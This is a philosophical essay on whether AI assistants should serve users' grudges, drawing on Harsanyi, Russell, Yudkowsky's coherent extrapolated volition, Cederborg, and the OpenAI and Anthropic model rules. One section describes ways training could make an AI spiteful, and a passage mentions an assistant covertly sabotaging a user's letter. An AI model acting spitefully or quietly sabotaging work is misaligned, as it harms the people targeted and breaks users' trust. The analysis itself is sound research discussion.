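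In many cases the AI may not need to know the user's motive. If hostile satisfaction counts for nothing, the AI can ask whether the request would be worth granting if nobody had a grudge. Two old speeding fines probably don't justify taking away a man's livelihood, whether Ruth or a stranger is asking. Evidence that Osler drives drunk would justify a complaint even if Ruth enjoyed making it. The tyre shop would be worth helping if it could survive as a business, but a plan to lose money indefinitely would look odd whoever proposed it. The AI must still count the other person's losses and check the facts, and under this test it will sometimes help people with vicious motives.

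Developers could also intervene earlier, during training. Macé and colleagues suggest filtering out human feedback that could select for spite. They mainly worry that an AI might itself become spiteful. They acknowledge that others could more easily exploit a less spiteful AI, but they do not think this makes reducing spite harmful overall.

### Russell's version for AI

Russell adopts Harsanyi's exclusion for machines, with some hesitation. He first considers a robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. If she enjoyed other people's suffering, the robot would look for legal or undetectable ways to cause it, then tell her the results so she could enjoy them. Making her liable for the damage would only encourage the robot to hide it, and legislators would struggle to close loopholes as fast as robots found them. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects to his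 insistence that we can't allow AIs that work only to please their owners.

A robot that served everyone equally would neglect its owner. In Russell's example, it leaves Harriet without dinner because people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and nobody would buy a robot like that. He concludes that robots will need some loyalty to their owners, so an owner's grudge could still outweigh a stranger's welfare unless something excluded it.

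Russell thinks it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" against sadism and malice. He is less sure about envy and pride, which he considers far more common. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Russell suggests giving such feelings little or no weight, but worries that they may be tied to self-esteem, so that ignoring them could have unintended effects.

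Excluding malice fits awkwardly with Russell's wider view that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes him as calling it a mistake to put values into machines, and excluding malice does put a value into the machine, even if nearly everybody shares it. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill is probably the best defence, since it bases the exclusion on the same goodwill that is the reason for serving preferences, and not on the designers' own tastes.

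Gardels also reports Russell's view that an AI which maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would respect different values. Decisions that affected only Chinese people or only Americans would reflect that group's preferences. Conflicts between the groups' preferences would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision. But Russell adds that if someone's religion requires killing you, your right to life outweighs that belief "every time", and he infers that the weight of a religious belief has an upper limit.

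Limiting the weight of each believer's preference would not be enough, because the preferences of a large enough congregation could still outweigh one life. Harsanyi's exclusion would not clearly apply either, since the believers might feel no ill will towards the person they thought they had to kill. To protect the right to life in every case, the machine has to limit the combined weight of the believers' preferences or rule out the killing before it adds up any preferences.

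## Whether people would still want revenge on reflection

It is reasonable to hope that people would give up many of their grudges once they had the facts and had calmed down, but they would keep some. If they gave up all of them, an AI that served informed preferences would have no revenge to carry out. Designers would not need a rule against hostile preferences, and nobody would have to overrule anyone's values. The grudges that remain matter more as the AI becomes more powerful.

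### Harsanyi's true preferences

Harsanyi believed a person's own wants are the only final test of what is good for them. He also thought it absurd to say we have as much duty to satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. To hold both views, he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones in his paper in Sen and Williams's collection. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are what he later called informed preferences.

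In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes a man with pneumonia who asks for a useless medicine because he has mistaken it for the one that would help him. Ruth Marren makes the same sort of mistake when she asks for Osler's licence, because she wants the dog's killer punished when nobody killed the dog.

Harsanyi makes two other points in that paper that apply to grudges. First, people can talk themselves into a preference by pretending to have it because it is fashionable, until they believe they do. A cousin of Joseph Tarn's who talks of revenge because the family expects it may be doing the same. Second, resentment spreads by association. Somebody who had a bad teacher may resent a stranger with the same accent, which makes no sense even if the teacher deserved the resentment.

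Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so he relies on the person's own considered judgement. If a drug addict reflects carefully on the facts and decides that he is better off keeping his habit, Harsanyi accepts that as his informed preference. By the same test, if Tarn reflects carefully and still wants Venner to suffer, that is his informed preference.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

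*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to the whole of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, proposed that a superintelligent machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The machine should then act where those wishes agree. He meant this as a starting point, because these imagined people might choose to replace the procedure with something else.

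He describes three ways in which such a prediction can be shaky, and grudges illustrate all of them:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Ruth's is short, because she would understand at once if someone told her about the slug pellets.
- Spread is unpredictability. Tarn might forgive Venner if the two of them happened to get talking, and otherwise never.
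- Muddle is self-contradiction. A man may resent the garage while it is open and feel cheated when it closes.

The less certain the prediction, the less the AI should act on it. Yudkowsky wanted doubts to count more against causing something than against preventing it, which would favour the targets of revenge. He added in a revision that these rules might not belong in the first version of the procedure.

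Yudkowsky's main example of hatred is a man called Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to one day hate nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

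Yudkowsky expects hatreds to cancel out when people disagree. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. The hatreds between the Dunmores and the Kells would cancel out in the same way. Ten people favour harming the Kells and ten oppose it, and the split is the same for harming the Dunmores. If five members of each family wish everybody well, those ten agree.

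But this works only when the hatred is mutual. If a thousand people hate one man who hates nobody, their wishes agree as well as Gandhi's and King's do. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might defeat a weak, confused one held by 60%. That would help a sizeable minority against a half-hearted majority, but it might not help one man against a thousand people who have thought about it and mean it.

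Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that most people would turn out badly, for example that only 20% of humanity is kind at heart and the rest would vote for a rule letting anyone create and torture conscious beings. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure. He expected that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong, and he did not want programmers with other values, such as members of al-Qaeda, to write in theirs. He also refused to have the AI extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He thought a good procedure would arrive at the preference for compassion without being given it, because that preference is itself a human judgement.

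Yudkowsky's safeguard was an off switch. Somebody he called the Last Judge could look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or stop everything, but could not change the details. Yudkowsky also wrote that he would refuse to help with some things even if people wanted them on reflection, and that the AI should refuse too. This is in tension with the rest of his proposal, which relies on people's wants to produce that refusal.

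### Taking away a grudge's supports

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later version of the proposal, gives the hopeful example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but could change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. Grudges often rest on things that such a talk could remove, as Ruth's does. Tarn's grudge is harder to remove, because Venner really did kill his brother.

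Suppose Tarn believes Venner started the fight and has never been sorry. Tarn is furious, expects to sleep better once the garage has closed, and thinks his relatives would despise him for letting the matter drop. An AI trying to work out what he would want on reflection could imagine removing his anger and each of these beliefs, one at a time.

| What changes | What Tarn loses | What he may still want |
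|---|---|---|
| He sees film of his brother throwing the first punch | His picture of Venner as the attacker | Punishment for going much too far |
| He reads a letter of apology that Venner wrote in prison and never posted | The need to force an admission out of him | A heavier penalty |
| His anger subsides | The urge to act at once | The same penalty, by fair means |
| He learns that closing the garage won't help him sleep | Any benefit to himself | Justice for his brother |
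| He discovers that his relatives are tired of the quarrel | The fear of shame | Justice for his brother |

Many people would stop wanting revenge well before the last step in the table. Research supports some of these steps. Carlsmith's students were wrong about how punishing would make them feel, and players in Bolle's games became less aggressive when they had to wait. But people in Gollwitzer and Bushman's experiments punished wrongdoers whether or not they expected to feel better, so correctly predicting how revenge will feel may change less than one would hope.

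The belief that remains in Tarn's case is that four years is too little for a man's life, and no fact in the table contradicts it.

The third row is also ambiguous. Calming Tarn down is a correction if his anger was stopping him from looking at the film, but not if he becomes calm by ceasing to mind that his brother is dead. A drug could do that and end the grudge, but an AI that then served his wishes would be serving a different man. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences assumes a "state of mind most conducive to rational choice", but does not specify how much grief a rational person may keep.

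Yudkowsky's appeal to the people we wish we were can also either weaken or strengthen a grudge. Fred hopes to stop hating, but if Tarn's ideal is a brother who never forgets, making him more like that ideal would strengthen his grudge.

When a correction is small, an assistant doesn't have to guess what the person would want. It can tell Ruth about the slug pellets and see what she asks for next. Yudkowsky thought that human helpers should go no further than their friends would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his decision. But Yudkowsky did not think a powerful machine would be helping Fred if it explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway. An assistant could accept Tarn's word about what he wants and still refuse to get it for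 him, but it would need a reason other than Tarn's preferences.

### Hatred that people have thought through

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Immanuel Kant held that a society about to disband should first execute its last murderer, even though nobody would be left to deter. A person can hold the retributivist view calmly and with all the facts. Better reasoning might show that it is a moral mistake, but philosophers have disagreed about it for centuries, so an AI could hardly assume that everyone would abandon it on reflection.

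The retribution people would still want on reflection is milder than most grudges because it has a limit. If Tarn thinks ten years would have been fair, he should be satisfied with six more. He would have no reason to want Venner's children to suffer or to follow Venner's misfortunes for life. Two retributivists could still keep a feud going if they disagreed about what punishment was deserved, as Tarn and Venner do.

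Some religious traditions contain wishes with no such limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and colleagues, quotes Thomas Aquinas as writing that the blessed in heaven will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. Althaus and colleagues stress that Christianity and Islam reserve this judgement for God, that many believers reject a literal reading, and that they know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell. They worry about people who misread the doctrine or use it to excuse their own cruelty. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg writes that people sincerely trying to be good have repeatedly wished to see heretics tormented. Making such people more conscientious would not obviously help.

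Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features that reinforce one another: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. Their examples include Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism. Certainty most undermines the idea of informed preferences. They describe a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" who shares other Nazis' hatred but adjusts his beliefs to the evidence, and so might change his mind. A true fanatic, by contrast, treats doubt as a sin and compromise as betrayal, and Althaus and colleagues think he might endorse his existing values even after idealised reflection.

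Most people would probably welcome correction about ordinary facts, but fanatics are the hard exception. A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that a fanatic's certainty is itself an error that more knowledge would cure. But Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to extrapolate people only in ways they would accept, and a fanatic would reject any process that might lead him away from his doctrine. The AI must then either respect that refusal and leave his hatred unchanged, or override it and impose a standard of reasoning he doesn't share.

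Fanatics who would still want revenge on reflection may be fewer than their movements suggest. Althaus and colleagues point out that many followers are ordinary people looking for meaning, that others merely conform, and that many fanatics can reform. Hatred can also cause harm without obvious zealotry. A reply posted under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, with Western encouragement, to a worldview that presented itself as free and rational.

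Harsanyi did not expect reflection to remove all malice. He wrote that some antisocial preferences "may very well be" a person's true ones, so he excluded them by a separate rule. The two remedies work better together. Reflection can help people like Ruth, whom the exclusion alone would leave without help, and it leaves fewer cases for the exclusion to cover. The exclusion is so hard to apply today because someone has to judge whether malice or principle is behind a preference. An AI that could predict what Tarn would want after years of thought could presumably make that judgement too.

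### Why the mistake grows with the machine

If a chatbot misjudges what Tarn would want on reflection, it writes one bad letter, and Venner can appeal. A superintelligent AI could fully act on a hatred that survives reflection and make the result permanent. Althaus and colleagues argue that advanced AI could let a fanatical regime crush all opposition, and that longer lives or digital copies of people might keep the same rulers in power indefinitely. With advanced AI, extreme punishment could also require few resources. In a comment on the essay, Althaus adds that when there is plenty for everyone, people may disagree less about practical policy and more about ultimate values, which are harder to trade or compromise on.

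A few people could do great harm under some versions of Yudkowsky's proposal. In one version, a delegate represents each person's extrapolated wishes in an imaginary parliament. The delegates bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome, although the AI never draws one. This gives minorities some bargaining power. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows that this arrangement gives far too much power to people who sincerely want others to suffer.

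Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that the other 99% value the best future at +1 and hell at −100. In the imaginary draw, they have a 99% chance of the best future and a 1% chance of hell, which averages 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. They would slightly prefer a future worth 0 to them, so they would give up everything they hoped for to rule out hell.

If hell is worse, they would accept worse terms. Suppose hell is worth −10,000 to them, which makes the draw worth about −99. They would then rationally agree to a certain punishment worth −98, provided the fanatics preferred that to gambling on the full punishment. Better reasoning on either side would not break the deal, because the fanatics are not bluffing.

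Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to Arbital in 2023 and wrote that it was reason enough not to start the bargaining from a random draw. Replacing the draw with a majority vote would instead let any stable majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg suggests letting each person control which preferences about them the AI takes into account. A wish about Steve, for example, would count only if it showed concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI counting it. Much like Harsanyi's exclusion, this would keep benevolent wishes and exclude the fanatics' hostile ones. It might also let a murderer block the wishes that his victim's family have about him, although their wish to be safe from him could still count if it is a wish about themselves.

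Arbital describes another safeguard. The AI would first work out what everyone would want, then check whether the result was tolerable by the standard of its builders' extrapolated wishes. If not, it would start again and leave out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act with no concern for others. If the second result also failed the check, the AI would shut down. The second attempt would probably leave out the fanatics, but it is less clear whether it would leave out Tarn, who cares about nearly everyone except Venner.

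All of this assumes that an AI could predict what people would want on reflection. Arbital presents the proposal as far too difficult for a first advanced AI, and suggests giving that AI a limited task instead.

### How an AI could become spiteful itself

An AI that serves Tarn's grudge will stop when Tarn gives it up, but an AI with a grudge of its own might not, because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk describe four ways training could make an AI spiteful.

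Inference from human preferences is the route most relevant to this question. If developers train an AI to imitate a person who often retaliates when there is nothing to gain, the AI may learn to want retaliation. Because it would be learning from manifest preferences, it could pick up a wish that the person would have dropped within a week. An AI trained on Ruth's messages from the spring would have no basis for distinguishing her anger from her settled values.

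Competition can also produce spiteful AIs. Suppose two AIs would each score 10 in a training game, but one gives up 1 point to destroy 3 of its rival's. It finishes with 9 points and its rival with 7. If developers keep whichever AI scores higher, they keep the spiteful one, even though it would have scored more by leaving its rival alone.

Spite can also be useful because it frightens others. An AI known to enjoy hurting its opponents, even when it loses by doing so, can get better terms from them, so training may favour the trait. Finally, an AI may learn something harmless in training and apply it badly elsewhere. For example, it might learn to threaten endless punishment for any betrayal. If the threat always worked, the AI would never carry it out in training, so it would never learn there that the punishment was excessive.

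Macé and colleagues suggest scoring AIs on their own results rather than on whether they beat others, using fewer zero-sum games, and telling people who provide examples how to avoid teaching spite. Their account is theoretical, and they are not confident that these measures would work on an AI whose goals had already gone wrong. They would also need to distinguish spite from reasonable punishment, because they want AIs to be able to deter aggression.

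### What evidence would help

The most useful experiment would recruit people with real grudges and ask what they wanted and why. Researchers would then give some of them, chosen at random, accurate information about the offence, time to calm down, and a chance to hear the other side. They would ask everyone again after a month and after a year, including whether they approved of how their wishes had changed. If most grudges disappeared except those based on a belief that the offender deserved punishment, satisfying informed preferences would deal with much of the problem and the exclusion could deal with the rest.

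The restorative justice trials that McGaughey and colleagues report come fairly close to testing whether victims would still want revenge on reflection. Meeting the offender reduced victims' wish for violent revenge. But victims can get an apology from a meeting as well as information, so we can't tell from the trials how much reflection alone would reduce that wish. The trials also measured the wish for violent revenge, which a victim might give up while still wanting a long prison sentence.

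Cheng and colleagues' experiments with affirming chatbots suggest that the result of reflection also depends on who leads it. An AI predicting what Tarn would want after talking things over would have to decide whom he talks to, because a vengeful uncle and a patient friend could lead him to different conclusions.

Althaus and colleagues' survey bears on considered hatred. It covered 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for analysis. The survey asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Some respondents agreed, also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Those who gave all three answers made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia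 and Turkey. Agreement that hell should be created correlated modestly (0.25 to 0.37) with scores for sadism and for fanatical attitudes.

Althaus and colleagues advise caution about these alarming numbers. The samples did not represent whole populations, the questions may have meant different things in translation, and people paid to fill in online surveys often click through quickly. Many respondents also contradicted themselves between questions. Even those who were consistent within a single survey gave only their first answers, and a person can tick "forever" without having thought about even a thousand years of pain. Asking the same people again after they had discussed the question with someone who disagreed would show how many of them meant it.

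## Norms and agreements in place of preferences

Joseph Tarn might see the film of the fight, read Venner's letter, think for a year and still want the garage closed. An assistant that serves his informed preferences would then have no reason to refuse him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for a reason in the assistant's job. A decent solicitor won't forge a document even when she understands that her client has thought hard about it and sincerely wants it, because forgery isn't part of a solicitor's job.

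### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is useful evidence of what somebody cares about but a poor goal for an AI system. Tarn's wish to close the garage might come from loyalty to his dead brother and from a drive to work that takes him past Venner's sign every morning. An assistant that treats the wish as evidence can ask Tarn what lies behind it instead of setting about closing the garage. Tarn could also show that loyalty by campaigning for longer manslaughter sentences, and a different route to work might help him more than he expects.

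They think informed preferences don't go far enough, because people sometimes change without learning anything. If Tarn decides to become more forgiving, he is no better informed than before. An AI that had to choose between the earlier Tarn and the later one would need some standard besides information. They also doubt that people can always weigh their values against one another. Tarn may have no answer to whether loyalty to his brother matters more than a quiet life, but a utility function requires one.

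None of this rules out revenge. If Tarn comes from a family that prizes vengeance, an assistant that looks for the values behind his request will correctly conclude that he values vengeance, and it will still need a reason to refuse.

### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI working for one person should be held to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what its user wants. When options are too different to compare, it supplies information and leaves the choice to the user. It puts the user's values ahead of their immediate request, and it also respects other people's values. So it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting somebody, and it might refuse to do the harm itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write "might" in both cases because they think society has to decide collectively what makes a good assistant.

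Developers could train for this by asking raters how a good assistant should answer a person in Ruth Marren's position. Ruth herself would rate a reply that backed her above one that asked what evidence she had, but raters asked this question could easily prefer the second reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that when people judge whether a reply is harmful, developers might choose raters from those whom the harm would most directly affect, or even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. For complaints about neighbours, that would mean asking people who have been the subject of one. The raters would then include people like Paul Osler, although such raters might also object to fair complaints.

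### The harm principle

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a limit of this kind applies John Stuart Mill's harm principle to assistants. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. An assistant following a similar rule would help its user with nearly anything, including things that were bad for the user, unless doing so would harm other people.

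Mill's principle limits coercion, and an assistant that declines to write a letter coerces nobody, because Ruth can write it herself. An assistant can therefore reasonably refuse to help with some things that a state should not forbid. That argument gets weaker as people come to depend on assistants. If three or four companies supplied nearly all assistants, and those assistants all refused the same request, the refusal would start to resemble a ban.

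Mill also didn't count every loss as a harm of the relevant kind. Someone who wins a post in a crowded profession disappoints the other candidates but doesn't wrong them. If Osler drives drunk, he has no right to his licence, and a complaint that gets it revoked wrongs him no more than a fair exam wrongs the people who fail. But a complaint based on an imaginary poisoning and two old speeding fines does wrong him. To tell these cases apart, an assistant needs norms about fair complaints. Most places already have some: the complaint should be true, it should concern his driving, and he should have a chance to reply.

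Under ordinary norms of competition, anyone may also open a shop opposite a rival, whatever the motive, so an assistant could help Tarn with his tyre shop if it were a real business.

Like the output filters that Goodin describes, a limit on harm protects the target no matter how many people want him hurt. But Gabriel warns that such limits may be hard to build into AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to raise a score as far as it can, much as an act utilitarian tries to produce the most happiness. It is less obvious how to make the system treat some actions as forbidden even when they would raise the score. Gabriel thinks constrained optimisation may be the most promising method, but designers have to specify every constraint in advance, and the system tends to follow them only approximately.

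### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The largest developers already publish norms for their assistants. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) addresses how an assistant should respond when a user wants help harming another person. Being helpful and avoiding harm conflict here, so OpenAI settles the matter with a chain of command. Root-level rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are instructions from OpenAI, the app's developer and the user, in that order. The model should do what the user asks unless a higher-ranked rule or instruction forbids it.

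The root-level rules are mostly prohibitions on conduct that could cause direct physical harm or break the law. OpenAI also commits to "red lines", under which nobody should use its models for violence, persecution or mass surveillance, among other things. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and the company organised this version around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both seem to cover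 Paul Osler, who isn't a user.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. But OpenAI now explains the purpose of root-level rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information and not breaking the law. Mowshowitz thinks this change is for the worse, but it may be a slight improvement for lawful feuds, since people like the Marrens do much of their damage with information.

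Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but for most requests Anthropic asks Claude to weigh harms against benefits. The considerations include how likely and severe a harm is, whether it can be undone, and whether Claude would cause it directly or through somebody else's free choice. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and pick the response that would be best as a policy for all of them.

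Under the constitution, Claude should also consider a user's stated intentions. It should tell a user how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not if he says the account is his grandmother's and he wants to steal her money. Anthropic uses negotiation as an example of how Claude should treat people on the other side of a dispute. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but not represent that party's interests.

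### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose Ruth tells an AI assistant that Osler poisoned her dog and that she wants him to lose his taxi licence for it. She asks the assistant to write a letter to the licensing office and to find anything it can against him.

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant would probably write Ruth some kind of letter, because her request is lawful and threatens nobody with violence. It would have reason to be careful about the contents, since she has no evidence for the poisoning and the October 2025 version of the rules lists spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an error to guard against. It is less clear that the assistant would search for anything against him. Speeding fines may be public record, but going through a man's past because of a dead dog fits poorly with OpenAI's commitment to privacy.

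Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would weigh Osler's livelihood against the chance that Ruth is right. Her stated motive counts against her, because she wants his licence taken away as a punishment and has said nothing about his driving. It helps to imagine everyone who might send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a complaint against a neighbour who they think has wronged them, and 300 are mistaken. If Claude stated every accusation as fact, it would put 300 innocent people at risk. It could instead describe only what each user saw and ask the authorities to look into it, which would serve the other 700 users nearly as well. Claude could do this without knowing whether Ruth was mistaken. Her letter would probably go to the police or an animal welfare officer, since a licensing office can't investigate a poisoning.

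Both sets of rules therefore support a more careful letter than the one that cost Osler his licence, and Anthropic's give more support for refusing to search through his past. This conclusion comes from reading the two documents, and models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. The documents also deal mainly with single requests, and each request in a feud can be reasonable on its own. The Marrens' extension did lack a permit, so an assistant could follow either set of rules and still help the Oslers report it. The harm comes from the series of requests, which neither family's assistant sees in full.

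### Whether dissuading an angry user is paternalism

Ruth could fairly object that she is an adult, her complaint is lawful and she didn't ask for advice about her temper. OpenAI's new Model Spec covers nearly this case in a passage Mowshowitz quotes about users who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not treat its own prediction of what the user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has ...". OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what somebody "really" wants is replacing that person's judgement with its own.

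This is reasonable for anything that affects only Ruth. The assistant can tell her that a vet could test for poison, or offer to keep the draft until morning, and she can still send it tonight. Once she has answered, asking again would be nagging. Deliberately writing a weak letter while appearing to help would be worse, because she would be relying on work the assistant had sabotaged.

Paternalism means overriding people for their own good. An assistant that refuses, for Osler's sake, to spread an unproven accusation is protecting someone other than Ruth, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. Ruth may still think it is wrong, but she would then be objecting that the assistant misjudged what she is allowed to do to Paul.

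A larger worry is that a company whose assistant decided which of its users' quarrels deserved to continue would have a good deal of control over those users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) connects the Model Spec with a wish for AI that isn't controlled by a few people. Publishing the rules lets people see and criticise the company's power, but the company still writes the rules.

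### Principles that enemies could accept

If companies shouldn't simply choose the norms, the norms have to come from somewhere else. Gabriel argues that theorists' main task is to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true morality and build it into machines. People will continue to disagree about morality, and an AI built on one group's answer would impose it on everyone else.

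Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar but more specific view. They think each kind of AI system should follow norms suited to its role, much as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They consider this more practical than asking an AI to maximise everybody's preferences, partly because no company or government has an incentive to build a machine that is equally benevolent to all. Norms require less of people, since the Marrens need no goodwill towards the Oslers to see the advantage of a rule that stops each family's assistant from searching through the other family's past.

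People may also find it easier to agree on a rule than on a scale for measuring outcomes. Tarn and Venner will probably never agree whether four years was enough for a man's life, so they could never agree how many points Venner's garage should be worth. They might still agree that nobody should make anonymous accusations.

Fairness can protect a person whom adding up preferences would not. Harsanyi's impartial chooser, who has an equal chance of being anybody, could still let ten avengers outvote one victim. The philosopher John Rawls imagined choosers who don't know the odds and therefore protect the worst position they might end up in. They would reject a rule that allowed killing whenever enough people wanted it, because one of them might be the man who is killed. Under T. M. Scanlon's version, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss, a principle fails if anyone could reasonably reject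 it. A man with a thousand enemies could reasonably reject a principle that counted the number of his enemies against him.

Real enemies may not agree on anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI can follow the norms people would agree on if they did negotiate. They add that much disagreement is harmless, because each side can use its own AI where the AI has little effect on outsiders. Neither reply helps much in a feud. The whole purpose of the requests is to harm the other side, so this is the kind of disagreement Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider dangerous. And if the assistant tells Tarn that he would have agreed to a rule under fair conditions, he can answer that he never agreed to it. But he relies on many other rules he never agreed to, including the one that stops Venner's relatives from publishing lies about his brother.

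### Why enemies may have no deal to make

A norm can limit what each side does with an AI, but the two sides usually have to settle a quarrel to end it. In bargaining theory, people settle when a deal leaves both sides better off than continuing to fight. Enemies may have no such deal available, even when fighting badly harms them both.

Suppose another year of the feud would leave the Marrens and the Oslers each 10 units worse off, through fees, lost trade and bad nights. Settling would spare each family that loss. But suppose each family also gets s units of satisfaction from every unit the other loses. Settling would then deprive each family of 10 × s units of satisfaction.

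| Value of the other family's loss (s) | Each family's gain from settling |
|---|---|
| 0 | +10 |
| 0.5 | +5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −2 |

At 1.2, both families would rather lose 10 and watch the other lose 10 than have peace. If the Oslers add a payment of 3 to the peace deal, the Marrens gain the 3 and also enjoy the Oslers' loss of it, which is worth another 3.6. The deal's value rises from −2 to +4.6 for the Marrens and falls from −2 to −8.6 for the Oslers. The two values add up to −4 whatever the payment, so no payment can make both families prefer peace.

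Compensation can work when the hostility is lopsided. Suppose the Marrens value the Oslers' losses at 1.5 and the Oslers value the Marrens' at only 0.4. Without a payment, settling is worth −5 to the Marrens and +6 to the Oslers. If the Oslers pay 3, settling is worth +2.5 to the Marrens and +1.8 to the Oslers, and both should accept. Some payment makes settling worthwhile for both families whenever their two values of s multiply to less than 1. In the simple model of retaliation, a feud dies out under the same condition, with s replaced by the harm each side returns. In both cases, one fairly forbearing family can be enough.

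The payment satisfies the Marrens partly because it hurts the Oslers. An AI that excluded hostile preferences would not count that satisfaction, and would rate peace as clearly better than feuding, at +20 for the two families together. But it would still need the Marrens to sign, so it would have to address their hostility in the negotiation even if it disapproved of it.

Unlike money, acknowledgement can reduce the hostility itself. Suppose both families start at 1.2, and Paul apologises for swearing at Ruth over the gate. If that lowers the Marrens' figure to 0.8, the product falls to 0.96, just low enough for a deal. If the Marrens then pay the Oslers 1, each family comes out 0.2 ahead. If Ruth also apologises for accusing him in front of the neighbours, and the Oslers' figure falls to 0.8, each family gains 2 from settling without any payment. The numbers are invented, but the effect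 is plausible, since victims in the experiments by Funk and colleagues cared about whether the offender understood what he had done. A vet's report on the slug pellets could do more than any apology, because it might bring Ruth's figure down to zero.

Even when there is a deal both families would accept, they may not find it, because each has a reason to hide how much it wants peace. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient mechanisms for bilateral trading* (1983) that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile at all, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside money. Something similar probably holds for feuding families, so even an honest and neutral mediator would miss some settlements.

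### Peace on the stronger side's terms

A deal that both sides prefer to fighting can still be a disgrace. Suppose Venner's relatives could do the Tarns 30 worth of damage, the Tarns could do only 5 in return, and neither family takes pleasure in the other's losses. If they settle and share the benefit equally, each family is 17.5 better off than in a feud. But under that settlement the Tarns, who are the dead man's family, pay his killer's family 12.5.

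A mediator that aimed only at agreement would count this as a success. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), Martin Luther King criticised moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to justice. An assistant that calmed every angry user would make the same mistake, because some of their grievances would be fair and calm benefits whoever already has the advantage.

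Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this objection by requiring that people benefit relative to a fair starting position. If that position excludes threats, the Tarns have nothing to buy off and owe Venner's family nothing. They also point out that fair agreements don't always benefit everybody, as when someone agrees to compensate another person for harm. A man who pays for a wall he knocked down gains nothing, but he may accept that he owes the money. A mediator could start from what each side might claim before a fair court and disregard the damage each could do to the other's windows.

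Courts and social norms can be unfair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many norms are oppressive and shape what people want in ways that are bad for them. If the licensing officer takes bribes, an assistant that sends Ruth through the proper channels leaves her case to an official who favors whoever paid last. Requiring that norms be justifiable to each person is supposed to catch such cases, because the people an oppressive norm harms could reasonably reject it, but this works only if somebody asks them.

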